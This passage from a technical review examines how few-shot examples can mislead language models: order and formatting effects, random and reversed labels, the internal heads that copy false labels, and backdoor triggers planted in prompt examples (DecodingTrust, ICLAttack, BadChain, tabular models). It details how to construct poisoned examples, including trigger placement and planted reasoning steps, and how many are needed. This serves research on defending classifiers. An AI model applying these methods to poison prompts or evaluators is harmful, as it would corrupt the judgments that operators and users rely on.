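Equalised odds difference, which compares error rates between the sexes and is zero for a perfect classifier, is a better guide here. Adding the 16 examples to a prompt that had none lowered it from 0.95 to 0.27 for GPT-4 and from 0.49 to 0.084 for GPT-3.5, while accuracy fell by 7.5 and 5.5 points. The experiment doesn't show that adding them would repair a prompt already full of skewed examples.

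### Order effects in newer models

On classification, order now matters much less than it did for the small GPT-3, but it still has an effect. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on classification, mathematics and other tasks, using ten sets of examples and ten orders of each. On average, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.97 points when they changed only the order and 2.25 when they changed only the set. For GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5, the figures were 2.3 and 2.0. If accuracy varies roughly along a bell curve, the best and worst of ten orders for GPT-5-nano would be about seven points apart, and an attacker could gain that much just by reordering the examples.

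Some of the apparent progress since 2021 depends on which models are compared. The full-size GPT-3 was already very stable on SST-2, and Li and colleagues didn't test the full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model.

The effect of order also depends on the kind of answer. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, a 2026 audit of order effects, reordering the examples changed at most 0.5% of the answers that Google's Gemini Pro and Flash gave to school mathematics problems, but 32% to 54% of their answers on a programming test. Many different programs can solve the same problem, so a changed program may still be correct. A one-word label is more like a mathematics answer, at least when the review is clear.

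Adding more examples doesn't always reduce the effect of their order. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that order had little effect on classification when the prompt contained many examples, as earlier work had found. But on reasoning tasks with worked solutions as examples, it reports that order mattered more as the number of examples grew.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a possible reason why order effects can cancel out. Some attention heads, the parts of a model that control how much each piece of text affects the next token, give more weight to later examples, while others counteract them. With twelve examples, reordering did not change the model's average preference for the right answer. Individual answers may still have depended on the order, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

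The balance of labels still affects some current models. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), a contest entry on detecting defamatory offences, found that label balance clearly affected Gemma-4 E4B, while order affected it only slightly. With Qwen3.5 9B, neither had much effect alone, but the effect of one depended strongly on the other.

Much larger effects appear when one prompt contains many inputs, such as a batch of the shop's reviews. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) found a gap of at least 40 points between the best and worst arrangements of the inputs for every model tested, including 40 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 70 for GPT-5.4 nano. These arrangements changed the order of the test inputs rather than the examples, and they were harsher than random shuffling because they deliberately put inputs with different labels in particular positions.

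### Formatting

Even the character between two examples can change a model's score. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators, such as a comma, a line break or a hash sign, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. GPT-4o scored 78.59% with "@" and 32.97% with "?". Its average over all the separators was 69.30%, so most of them must have scored far above the worst. The gap was 18 to 29 points for three small open models and 16 points for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

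A model can choose the right answer and still score low if software can't read its output. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared five families of output format on four models and seven tasks, and found that much of the difference in accuracy came from whether software could read the answer. The effect varied sharply between models. Similar reading failures may account for some of GPT-4o's drop, although Su and colleagues didn't separate unreadable answers from wrong ones.

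Newer GPT models were not steadily more robust in these results. *PromptResponse* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison of plain text, Markdown and two data formats found that format affected GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5. However, GPT-4o had the largest gap in Su and colleagues' MMLU tests. Developers normally choose the separator, so it is more likely to cause accidental errors than to let outsiders manipulate the model. Naming the separator in the instruction often helped, and it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average MMLU score from 49.7% to 63.9%.

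## Do mislabelled or misleading examples mislead the model?

Every example in the shuffling experiments had a true label. But someone who can correct the shop's classifier can also enter false labels, so that reviews full of praise appear in the prompt as Negative. The findings of two well-known studies seem to conflict on the effect of false labels. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in a prompt with random ones and found that scores hardly fell. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels and found that some large models gave the wrong answer most of the time.

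The two findings are mostly compatible, because random labels and reversed labels give the model different evidence, and Min and colleagues did not test the models that followed reversed labels.

### Random labels

Min and colleagues tested six language models, from 774 million weights to the full-size GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They compared prompts with no examples, prompts with 16 correctly labelled examples, and prompts with 16 examples that they labelled at random from the permitted set. They scored multiple choice by accuracy and classification by macro-F1, a measure that gives rare labels as much weight as common ones.

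Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases. The average drop was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. GPT-3 was tested on only six of the datasets because of the cost.

Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. In most settings, replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Listing only inputs or only labels was about as bad as giving no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned in training which reviews are positive, and that the examples mainly showed it what the inputs look like, which labels exist and how to lay out the answer.

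One reason not to rely too heavily on the small average drop is that results varied between datasets. On a set of financial news phrases, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, by nearly 14 points.

The other reason is the way they read out the answers. They used two methods:

- Direct: pick the label y with the highest P(y | examples, x), where x is the test input.
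- Channel: pick the label y with the highest P(x | examples, y), with each example's label placed before its input.

The shop's classifier uses the direct method. With that method, three of the smaller models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even when the labels were correct, so false labels couldn't lower their accuracy much. Min and colleagues' main comparison, which includes GPT-3, uses the channel method. A pipeline that only reads the label the model writes can't use that method.

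### Reversed labels

Wei and colleagues used six tasks with two labels each, such as sorting film reviews or detecting hate speech. Each prompt had 16 examples per label, and they reversed a growing share of these labels while keeping the true labels for the test inputs. A model that was right 90% of the time would therefore fall to 10% if all the example labels were reversed and it followed them perfectly.

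The largest reported drop was in text-davinci-002, a model from OpenAI's InstructGPT family, which was trained to follow instructions. Its average accuracy fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all labels reversed, far below what guessing would produce. The accuracy of PaLM, a Google model, fell to as low as 31%. Small models changed much less and often stayed above 50%.

GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues describe this as removing what the model learned in training without overriding it, and consider it consistent with Min and colleagues' results. That seems right as a statement about learning, but an attacker who only wants to ruin the shop's classifier doesn't need the model to learn the opposite rule, because a classifier that guesses is already useless.

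### Why the results differ

The share of wrong labels explains much of the difference. Suppose a task has two equally common labels and a share r of the examples is wrong. The right examples outnumber the wrong ones by

(1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r

as a share of all the examples. With correct labels this is 1. Random labels are wrong about half the time, which gives 0, so the examples contain no rule about which reviews are positive and the model can fall back on its training. When every label is wrong the result is −1, and the examples show a perfectly consistent rule that happens to be the opposite of the true one.

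In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found that with 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 15 points lower with random labels than with correct ones, 12 points lower with half the labels wrong and 28 points lower with all of them wrong. For tasks with more than two labels, "wrong" means that every example from one class gets the same false label.

The 15-point loss is well above the range that Min and colleagues found. The number of examples is a likely reason, since the accuracy gap between correct and wrong labels tended to grow as Halawi and colleagues added examples. When Min and colleagues made all 16 labels wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples.

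Model size matters too. Google trained versions of PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights on the same data, and the larger versions followed reversed labels more. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test with 16 examples on other model families and found the same tendency in both base and chat models. However, size may not explain the contrast between GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, because OpenAI hadn't published the size of text-davinci-002 and the two models also differed in training.

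Training to follow instructions made one family of models more resistant to reversed labels, but an operator can't assume that it protects another. It could be expected to help, since the instruction still asks for the true sentiment. The cleanest comparison is between PaLM and Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM with instruction training added. Flan-PaLM never scored below chance, even with every label reversed. But text-davinci-002 also had instruction training, and it followed reversed labels more than any PaLM model did.

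### Newer models and reasoning models

Small open models still behave much as GPT-3 did. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight of them, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on eight tasks. The fullest results are for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose accuracy averaged 69.5% with no examples, 79.3% with eight correctly labelled examples and 52.8% with eight whose labels were reversed. On film reviews, a single example with a reversed label lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40.

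Krishna Kumar concludes that few-shot prompts can't change what labels mean to models of this size, citing a "semantic override rate" of zero. That rate isn't evidence, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed label, which is impossible. The accuracy figures are more useful, and they do show that the model became confused without adopting the opposite rule. On a news-topic task with reversed examples, Llama gave the true label 43.9% of the time and the reversed label only 20.8%. The remaining 35.3% matched neither.

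The task made a large difference. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, Llama scored 40.6% with no examples, 78.4% with correct ones and 71.6% with reversed ones. Even reversed examples were much better than none, which fits Min and colleagues' view that examples convey more than the link between inputs and labels. On another task, which asks whether a list of movements leads back to the starting point, *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that models struggled to adopt reversed labels from examples alone. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that state space models and hybrids, which process text differently from standard transformers, also did significantly worse when all the examples were wrong.

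DeepSeek-R1, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, followed reversed labels almost perfectly. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested it on 100 film reviews from SST-2, with 16 examples per label:

| Share of wrong labels | Accuracy | Average length of reasoning (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 406.5 |
| 25% | 94% | 768.6 |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542.4 |
| 75% | 30% | 2,411.7 |
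| 100% | 6% | 1,184.3 |

R1's accuracy fell by only four points when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the corrections discussed earlier, an attacker who gets one false example into a prompt of five controls 20% of the labels. Judging by this result, that would lower overall accuracy only slightly. But the wrong labels in this test were on random examples, whereas a similarity search could fill most of the five places with the attacker's examples.

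R1's reasoning was longest when 75% of the labels contradicted its training and the rest ruled out a simple reversal. In one case, R1 rejected the idea that the labels were reversed and settled on a rule about whether the review contained an even number of "e"s.

R1 may not have made a mistake by following the reversed labels. The prompt had no instruction, so the 32 examples were the only description of the task, and they were all consistent with each other. Developers rely on the same behaviour when they use examples to teach a convention of their own, as Dosu does.

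The three clearest results differ in too many ways to show what reasoning adds:

| Model | Examples | Instruction | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, all reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (average of six tasks) | 32 | Not central to the test | 90.3% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (SST-2) | 8 | Yes | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (SST-2) | 32 | No | 98% | 6% |

R1 is much larger than Llama 8B, saw four times as many examples and had no instruction that conflicted with them. Reasoning might have made it more or less susceptible. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) offers a rare direct comparison, using image tasks in which correct examples contradict what a model learned in training. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL did about as well as the ordinary one. None of these studies reversed the labels for GPT-4 or a later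 GPT model.

### What happens inside the model

A transformer processes text in layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, and after the last layer the model converts the list for the final token into a score for each possible next token. Halawi and colleagues wanted to know at which layer false examples take effect. They used a technique called the logit lens, which applies that last conversion early:

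scores after layer ℓ = W × LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the final token's list of numbers after layer ℓ, LayerNorm rescales it, and W is the matrix the model normally applies only after the last layer. The result shows which label the model would give if it stopped after layer ℓ.

The experiment covered 11 models and 14 datasets. Predictions read from the early layers were about equally accurate whether the examples were right or wrong. Beyond a certain depth, accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, this divergence began between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets.

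To check that the later layers were responsible, they switched them off by setting their output to zero:

| Model | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, late layers off | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The table supports a weaker version of Halawi and colleagues' initial conjecture that a model given false examples "knows" the right answer but copies the wrong one. The middle layers favour the right answer more often than the final layer does, but in many cases they don't favour it either. GPT-J gained ten points without its late layers, but at 47.7% it was far below the 65.5% it reached with correct examples. GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models, gained less than one point.

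For GPT-J, switching off only the attention heads in the late layers worked almost as well as switching off the layers entirely. This led Halawi and colleagues to look for heads that copy false labels. They started from induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues had described in 2022. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely.

A false induction head does something similar with examples that belong to the same class. In a toy task, the researchers had models sort words into plants, sports and animals, and the prompt labelled tomato, garlic and kale as "sport". When the test input was "beet", one head attended to the word "sport" after each of the other vegetables. To find such heads, they gave each head a score:

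PM = (attention to labels of same-class examples) − (attention to labels of other examples) ÷ (number of labels − 1)

Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels after vegetables and a total of 0.2 on the labels after sports and animals. With three labels, its score is 0.6 − 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.5. A head that gave equal attention to all the labels would score zero if the classes were equally common.

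They then removed the five heads in GPT-J with the highest scores, about 1% of the total. On average over the 14 datasets, this closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples, and it did little harm when the examples were correct. Removing five random heads had almost no benefit. Because they picked the heads using only the toy task, the heads seem to have the same effect across very different subjects.

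However, more than 60% of the gap remained, so other parts of the model must contribute. Removing the heads closed just 15% of the gap when only half the labels were wrong, which is the more realistic case for a shop whose example store mixes honest and false corrections.

The copying helps explain why consistency matters. The heads all push towards the same false answer if every vegetable in the prompt has the label "sport", but they push in different directions if the labels are random. GPT-J's errors fit this account, because they were not just random mistakes. On tasks with more than two labels, the model chose the false label that the examples called for about twice as often after 40 wrong examples as at the start.

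*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) argues that copying a single earlier label doesn't fully explain how examples mislead models. Liu gave small base models eight examples labelled from a set of five nonsense words, assigned without any pattern. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on the five words and less than 0.2% on the sensible answer. They had apparently learned from the examples which words could appear in the label position, even though the examples contained no information about when to use each one. This matches the large drop that Min and colleagues saw with random English words.

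Liu also read out answers from the layers of Llama 3.2 1B after giving every example the same label, an extreme case of label imbalance. The right answer scored nearly 100% in layers 9 to 11 but 0% by layer 14. It also fell with balanced labels, to 49%, so the identical labels can't explain the whole drop.

### A near-identical example with the opposite label

The experiments so far used false labels. *DecodingTrust* includes two tests of examples that might mislead a model even though their labels are correct.

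In the first, Wang and colleagues paired a test input with a near-copy in which a small change led to a different label. They put the near-copy in the prompt with its correct label, then asked the model about the original. Of the six datasets they used, four contained questions about grammar and two covered natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). In an inference question, changing a word in the premise can turn an implication into a contradiction.

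A model that copies labels from similar text should fail this test. Where the prompt had other examples, the near-copy came last, so recency bias would also have favoured the wrong answer. Yet neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 did noticeably worse, and both often did much better:

| Task | Model | No examples | Near-copy only | 16 examples | 16 examples and near-copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, premise changed (SNLI-RP) | GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
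| | GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Does the sentence contain an adjective? | GPT-3.5 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| | GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Does it use a "control" construction? | GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| | GPT-4 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.87 |

For GPT-3.5 on SNLI-RP, one near-copy helped more than 16 ordinary examples. The grammar tasks show why it might help. "Control" is an obscure linguistics term, and 16 ordinary examples barely improved on guessing. Two sentences that differ only in the relevant word make it much clearer what the question is about.

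Wang and colleagues conclude that the models could understand the difference between the two texts. On the grammar tasks, however, a model could also score 100% by reversing the label of the most similar example, because there are only two answers and the near-copy always has the opposite one. The prompt doesn't include an instruction to do that, but the test can't rule it out.

The test used no false labels, so the result doesn't show that the models resist them. A correctly labelled near-copy marks the boundary between two labels. If an attacker gave the near-copy the same label as the original, it would mark the boundary in the wrong place.

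### Examples that link a pattern to a label

Wang and colleagues' second test examined spurious correlations using HANS, a collection of inference questions built around grammatical patterns that can suggest the wrong answer. In the "Verb" pattern, the hypothesis repeats a clause from the premise. For example, "the professors knew that the students ran" implies that the students ran, but "the lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" doesn't imply that the tourists shouted.

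Each prompt had 16 examples. Eight contained the pattern and all had the same label, such as "entailment" (the premise implies the hypothesis). The other eight came from a general dataset and had the opposite label. Every label was correct, but a model could learn to treat the pattern as a sign of entailment. The researchers tested the model on 2,000 questions with the pattern, half of which were entailments, and reported overall accuracy and the gap in accuracy between the two halves.

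Because the halves are equal in size, the accuracy on each half is the overall accuracy plus or minus half the gap. The last column below gives both values for the "Verb" pattern, with small rounding errors.

| Model | Label linked to the pattern | Accuracy | Gap | Accuracy on the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No examples | 0.58 | 0.84 | 1.00 and 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | Non-entailment | 0.51 | 0.98 | 1.00 and 0.02 |
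| GPT-4 | Entailment | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1.00 and 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | No examples | 0.59 | 0.81 | 1.00 and 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | Non-entailment | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.93 and 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 | Entailment | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.99 and 0.13 |

Wang and colleagues write that the non-entailment examples misled GPT-4 into "totally biased predictions". The predictions were almost totally biased, with a gap of 0.98, but they had already been heavily biased before the examples, with a gap of 0.84. GPT-4's accuracy then was 0.58, not much better than the 0.50 that guessing would give. With the examples, its accuracy on its weaker half fell from about 16% to 2%. "Misled" is a fair description of that drop, but GPT-4 had not been working well as a classifier before the examples.

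The published gap doesn't show which half was weaker, but the other rows offer some evidence. GPT-4's gap grew when the examples pointed to non-entailment and shrank when they pointed to entailment, which would make sense if GPT-4 already tended to answer "non-entailment" for this pattern. GPT-3.5's gap changed in the opposite way, so it probably tended to answer "entailment". The non-entailment examples that hurt GPT-4 would then have corrected GPT-3.5's bias, which would explain why its accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.78.

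The non-entailment examples did not reduce GPT-4's accuracy on patterns it already handled well. Its accuracy stayed at 1.00 on passive sentences and rose from 0.95 to 1.00 on one type of relative clause. GPT-3.5's accuracy on passive sentences fell from 1.00 to 0.95. Wang and colleagues judge GPT-3.5 to be more easily misled than GPT-4 on this task.

The test includes no prompts with 16 examples in which the pattern appears equally often with both labels. Some of the change from the zero-shot scores may therefore come from simply having examples, rather than from the false link between pattern and label.

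## Can examples plant a hidden trigger?

The grammatical patterns in HANS occur naturally in the questions, but an attacker can create a pattern on purpose by adding the same rare word to several examples and giving them all one label. If the model learns to link the word with the label, the word becomes a trigger and the prompt contains a backdoor. Planting this backdoor only requires access to the prompt, while most earlier backdoors required tampering with a model's training data or weights, which outsiders can't reach in a commercial GPT model.

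In the shop's classifier, the poisoned prompt might contain these four examples, where "[trigger]" stands for the added word:

| Example review | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|
| "The handle snapped off in the first week." | Negative |
| "Leaks from the base. [trigger]" | Positive |
| "Far too loud for a small kitchen." | Negative |
| "Stopped heating after a month. [trigger]" | Positive |

All four reviews are complaints. If the attack works, the model labels a new complaint Positive when it contains the trigger and Negative when it doesn't, so tests on ordinary reviews don't reveal the attack.

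The trigger also has to appear in the test input, which is easy to arrange for an attacker who writes that input, such as a spammer trying to get past a filter. It is harder for a seller who wants to hide complaints about a kettle, because customers write those. The seller could try a trigger that customers will use anyway, such as the kettle's model name, but the experiments below mostly used words and sentences that are rare in ordinary text.

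### Four triggers and three mixtures

Wang and colleagues tested backdoors on film reviews from SST-2, with 16 examples per prompt and Positive as the attacker's label. They tried four kinds of trigger:

- Word: a meaningless token, inserted twice at random places in the review.
- Sentence: a neutral sentence about watching a film.
- Syntax: a paraphrase that gives every triggered review the same sentence structure.
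- Style: a paraphrase in the style of the Bible.

They also varied which examples carried the trigger. In the "mixed" prompts, they drew 16 reviews at random, put the trigger into eight and labelled those eight Positive. The "all-negative" prompts were the same except that all 16 reviews were negative, as in the table above. In the "all-triggered" prompts, they drew 16 reviews at random and gave all of them the trigger and the Positive label.

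| Mixture | Model | Word | Sentence | Syntax | Style | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | GPT-3.5 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.92–0.94 |
| | GPT-4 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.95–0.96 |
| All-negative | GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.87–0.94 |
| | GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.95–0.96 |
| All-triggered | GPT-3.5 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.76–0.95 |
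| | GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.92–0.95 |

The columns named after triggers give the attack success rate. With the word trigger, GPT-4 went from 0.11 in the mixed prompts to 0.89 in the all-negative ones, although both had eight triggered examples. Wang and colleagues don't explain this jump, but the structure of the prompts suggests a reason. How much the trigger reveals about the label can be written as

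D = P(Positive | trigger) − P(Positive | no trigger)

where each term is a share of the examples in the prompt. In the all-negative prompts, every triggered example is Positive and every other example is Negative, so D = 1 − 0 = 1. The trigger predicts the label perfectly, and nothing else in the reviews does, because they are all complaints. In the mixed prompts, about half of the untriggered examples are Positive, so D is about 0.5. Sentiment is also a good guide there. About four of the eight triggered reviews were positive to begin with, which leaves only about four of the 16 labels false. GPT-4 could treat those four as noise and keep judging the reviews by what they say.

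The all-triggered prompts have no untriggered examples, so D is undefined, and the examples don't show whether the trigger matters or the answer is always Positive. GPT-4's success rates with the word and sentence triggers were lower than in the all-negative prompts, but they varied a lot between runs (0.71 ± 0.21 for the word), so this difference is less certain than the jump from 0.11.

The results table has no control in which triggered reviews follow honest examples, but clean accuracy gives a rough substitute. The low success rates in the mixed prompts imply that nearly all the triggered test reviews were negative, since positive ones would have been labelled Positive anyway. If half of the ordinary test reviews are negative, the share of them that the model wrongly calls Positive can't be more than

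2 × (1 − clean accuracy)

For GPT-4 with the word trigger and all-negative prompts, that limit is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, but the success rate was 0.89, so the trigger clearly had a large effect. For GPT-3.5, the limit is 0.26 and the success rate was 0.30, so the trigger may have added very little. GPT-3.5's best result, 0.55 in the all-triggered prompts, is also close to its limit of 0.48. Wang and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples confused GPT-3.5, whereas GPT-4 treated the trigger as an additional feature. Majority-label bias could produce the same confusion, because all 16 examples were labeled Positive.

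Syntax and style were weaker triggers than words and sentences in most of these tests. Some successes of syntax and style triggers may be ordinary errors, because unusual writing is harder to classify. In *DecodingTrust*, Wang and colleagues found that without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 correctly classified 83% to 85% of Bible-style reviews, depending on the rewriting method, and GPT-3.5 correctly classified 63% to 71%.

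### Position, and a trigger named in the instruction

It is unclear whether poisoned examples work better close to the test input. Wang and colleagues write that they do, and repeat the claim in the summary of the conference version of *DecodingTrust*, but their results table shows the opposite. With the word trigger and all-negative prompts, GPT-3.5's success rate was 0.62 with the poisoned examples first and 0.06 with them last. For GPT-4, the rates were 0.86 and 0.45.

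Swapped column headings would explain the conflict. Recency bias makes a swap plausible, since eight Positive labels just before the test input should push GPT-3.5 towards Positive, and the arrangement with the higher success rate also had the lower clean accuracy (0.78 against 0.93). This is only a guess, though, and the experiment doesn't support either direction until someone checks the headings against the original data.

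The trigger's position within each review seemed to matter less. A single trigger word worked most often at the beginning of the review, with success rates of 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 0.85 for GPT-4, and least often at the end, with rates of 0.34 and 0.67. GPT-4's rate for the end has a spread of ±0.51. If that is a standard deviation, the attack must have worked almost every time in some runs and almost never in others. The success of a single attempt would depend on which examples ended up in the prompt.

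In their last experiment, the researchers took the mixed prompts with the word trigger, which had worked poorly, and stated the trigger and its label in the instruction. The attack's success rate on GPT-4 rose from 0.11 to 1.00, while clean accuracy stayed at 0.95. On GPT-3.5, the success rate rose only from 0.17 to 0.35. GPT-4 could therefore apply the rule along with the ordinary task, and had failed earlier because it didn't infer the rule from the mixed examples. This is less interesting as an attack, because someone who can rewrite the developer's instruction hardly needs the examples.

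### Triggers with correct labels

Anyone who reads the poisoned examples in the kettle prompt will notice that the labels are wrong. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this with an attack called ICLAttack, which leaves every label correct. To attack the shop's classifier, the attacker would add the trigger to some of the genuine complaints, which keep their Negative label, and leave the other examples unchanged. The classifier should then label even a review full of praise Negative if it contains the trigger.

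The researchers tested open models with 1.3 to 180 billion weights, using 10 to 12 examples per prompt, four to six of them poisoned. On SST-2, a trigger sentence made five of Meta's OPT models label an average of 94.25% of positive reviews Negative. Their clean accuracy averaged 91.69%, compared with 91.30% without the attack. A control on the three smallest models shows that the poisoned examples caused this. When none of the examples were poisoned, the same sentence in the test input changed only 1% to 2.6% of the answers to Negative.

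The success of correct labels is surprising given GPT-4's 0.11 in the mixed prompts, where some labels were false. One possible explanation is that the models copy the label from earlier examples. By default, the trigger sentence came at the end of the review, directly before the words that introduce the label. An induction head would find the same sentence earlier in the prompt and make the label that followed it more likely. The results for other positions fit this explanation. With OPT-6.7B, the success rate was 99.78% with the sentence at the end, 36.19% at the start and 19.80% at random positions. A rare word at the end also did worse than the sentence, averaging 52% over the five models, perhaps because it gives the model less text to match.

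The choice of label words may have helped too. In the sentiment template that Zhao and colleagues print, the triggered complaint is labeled "bad" and an untriggered one "negative". Both labels are correct, but if the whole prompt follows this pattern, the trigger has its own label word, which should make the link easier to learn. A shop that allows only two labels would prevent the trigger from having its own.

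A second version of ICLAttack uses the wording that connects a review to its label as the trigger, and leaves the reviews unchanged. The attacker changes this wording in some of the negative examples and in the test input. The attack succeeded for an average of 96.03% of positive reviews with the same five OPT models. An ordinary customer couldn't use it, because the developer's code supplies the wording, but a dishonest supplier of the classifier could.

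The paper's only result for an OpenAI GPT model comes from a summarisation test with GPT-4, in which the researchers changed the labels and added a biased instruction. This result therefore doesn't show that the version with correct labels works on GPT-4.

### Triggers in the reasoning

Developers often use chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask a model to reason step by step before it answers and write out the steps in the examples. Changing only the final answers in these examples is not a very effective attack. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach, using the *DecodingTrust* method, on six reasoning tasks and four models. The attack succeeded at most 18.3% of the time with any model.

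Their own attack adds a step to the reasoning. An honest example has the form

[q, x₁, …, x_M, a]

where q is the question, x₁ to x_M are the reasoning steps and a is the answer. The poisoned version is

[q + t, x₁, …, x_M, x*, a*]

Here t is the trigger, x* is the planted step and a* is the answer that follows from it. In the arithmetic tasks, the planted step multiplied the result by 2.1, so a model that had correctly calculated 20 would answer 42 after reasoning that looks complete. In the multiple-choice tasks, the planted step changed the answer to the next letter.

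BadChain did badly against the question-answering agent in the AgentPoison study, where the search rarely picked its records. In the original BadChain study, Xiang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker can edit the whole prompt, including the user's question. This could happen, for example, if the victim hired a dishonest prompt-writing service or if someone intercepted the prompt on its way to the model.

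The attack success rate in *BadChain* counts cases in which the model carries out the planted step, even if its earlier working was wrong. A stricter rate requires the exact answer that the attacker wanted, so the model also has to solve the problem. The stricter rate matters if the attacker wants a particular false number rather than just any wrong answer. With a rare phrase as the trigger, GPT-4 carried out the planted step on 95.3% of problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, but gave the attacker's exact answer on only 47.7%. For Llama 2, which solved only about a third of these problems without an attack, the rates were 89.1% and 6.7%.

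The planted step seems to work because it gives the trigger a meaning. When Xiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to interpret the trigger phrase, it usually described a special operation added to the normal calculation. When the examples had changed answers but no planted step, GPT-4 replied that the phrase had no significant role in the questions.

The link could still depend on the trigger's position. The examples had the trigger at the end of the question. When the test question had it at the beginning instead, GPT-4's success rate on school arithmetic problems fell from 97.0% to 10.0%, but its rate on yes-or-no questions stayed at 100%.

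The shop's classifier answers in one word, so it has no reasoning to poison. LangSmith's evaluators are more exposed to poisoned reasoning because their stored corrections include an explanation as well as a score.

### How many poisoned examples are enough

In two of *DecodingTrust*'s three mixtures, half of the examples carried the trigger, so an attacker would have to control eight examples in a 16-example prompt. ICLAttack needed somewhat fewer. Zhao and colleagues found that its success rate on SST-2 rose quickly with the number of poisoned examples and stayed above 90% once there were more than four. BadChain's success with GPT-4 also generally grew with the share of poisoned examples, except on one multiple-choice task. Xiang and colleagues found that 20 test questions were enough to identify the best share, so an attacker can tune the attack with little testing.

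Much smaller shares can work in models that take thousands of examples. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. These models classify rows of a table and are not GPT models, but like GPT models they can learn a task from labelled examples supplied with each request. The examples were 2,000 records of network traffic, half benign and half malicious. The attacker added a trigger to some of these records and labelled those benign, then added the same trigger to malicious test records.

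| Poisoned rows (of 2,000) | Share | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| 40 | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 400 | 20% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are the shares of triggered malicious records in the CIC-IDS2017 dataset that the models classified as benign. Even with 400 poisoned rows, accuracy on clean records was above 99.8%. False labels without a trigger had far less effect. Relabelling 20% of the rows left TabPFN-2.5 with 98.9% accuracy and TabICL with 88.2%. XGBoost, a conventional classifier, was trained on clean data and never classified a triggered malicious record as benign. The effect must therefore come from the poisoned rows, not from trigger values that look benign in themselves.

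The trigger was deliberately extreme. It set several columns to ten standard deviations above the average, a combination unlikely in ordinary traffic, which made it very easy to distinguish. Ten rows were already nearly enough for the trigger to work, so the experiment doesn't show how the effect grows at smaller shares.

The result also limits the explanation given above for GPT-4. The untriggered rows had both labels, so D was close to 0.5, much as in the mixed prompts, but the attack almost always worked. Prior knowledge may explain the difference. GPT-4 can judge a film review without any examples, while the two table models need the supplied rows to learn what malicious traffic looks like.

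### Are better models more vulnerable?

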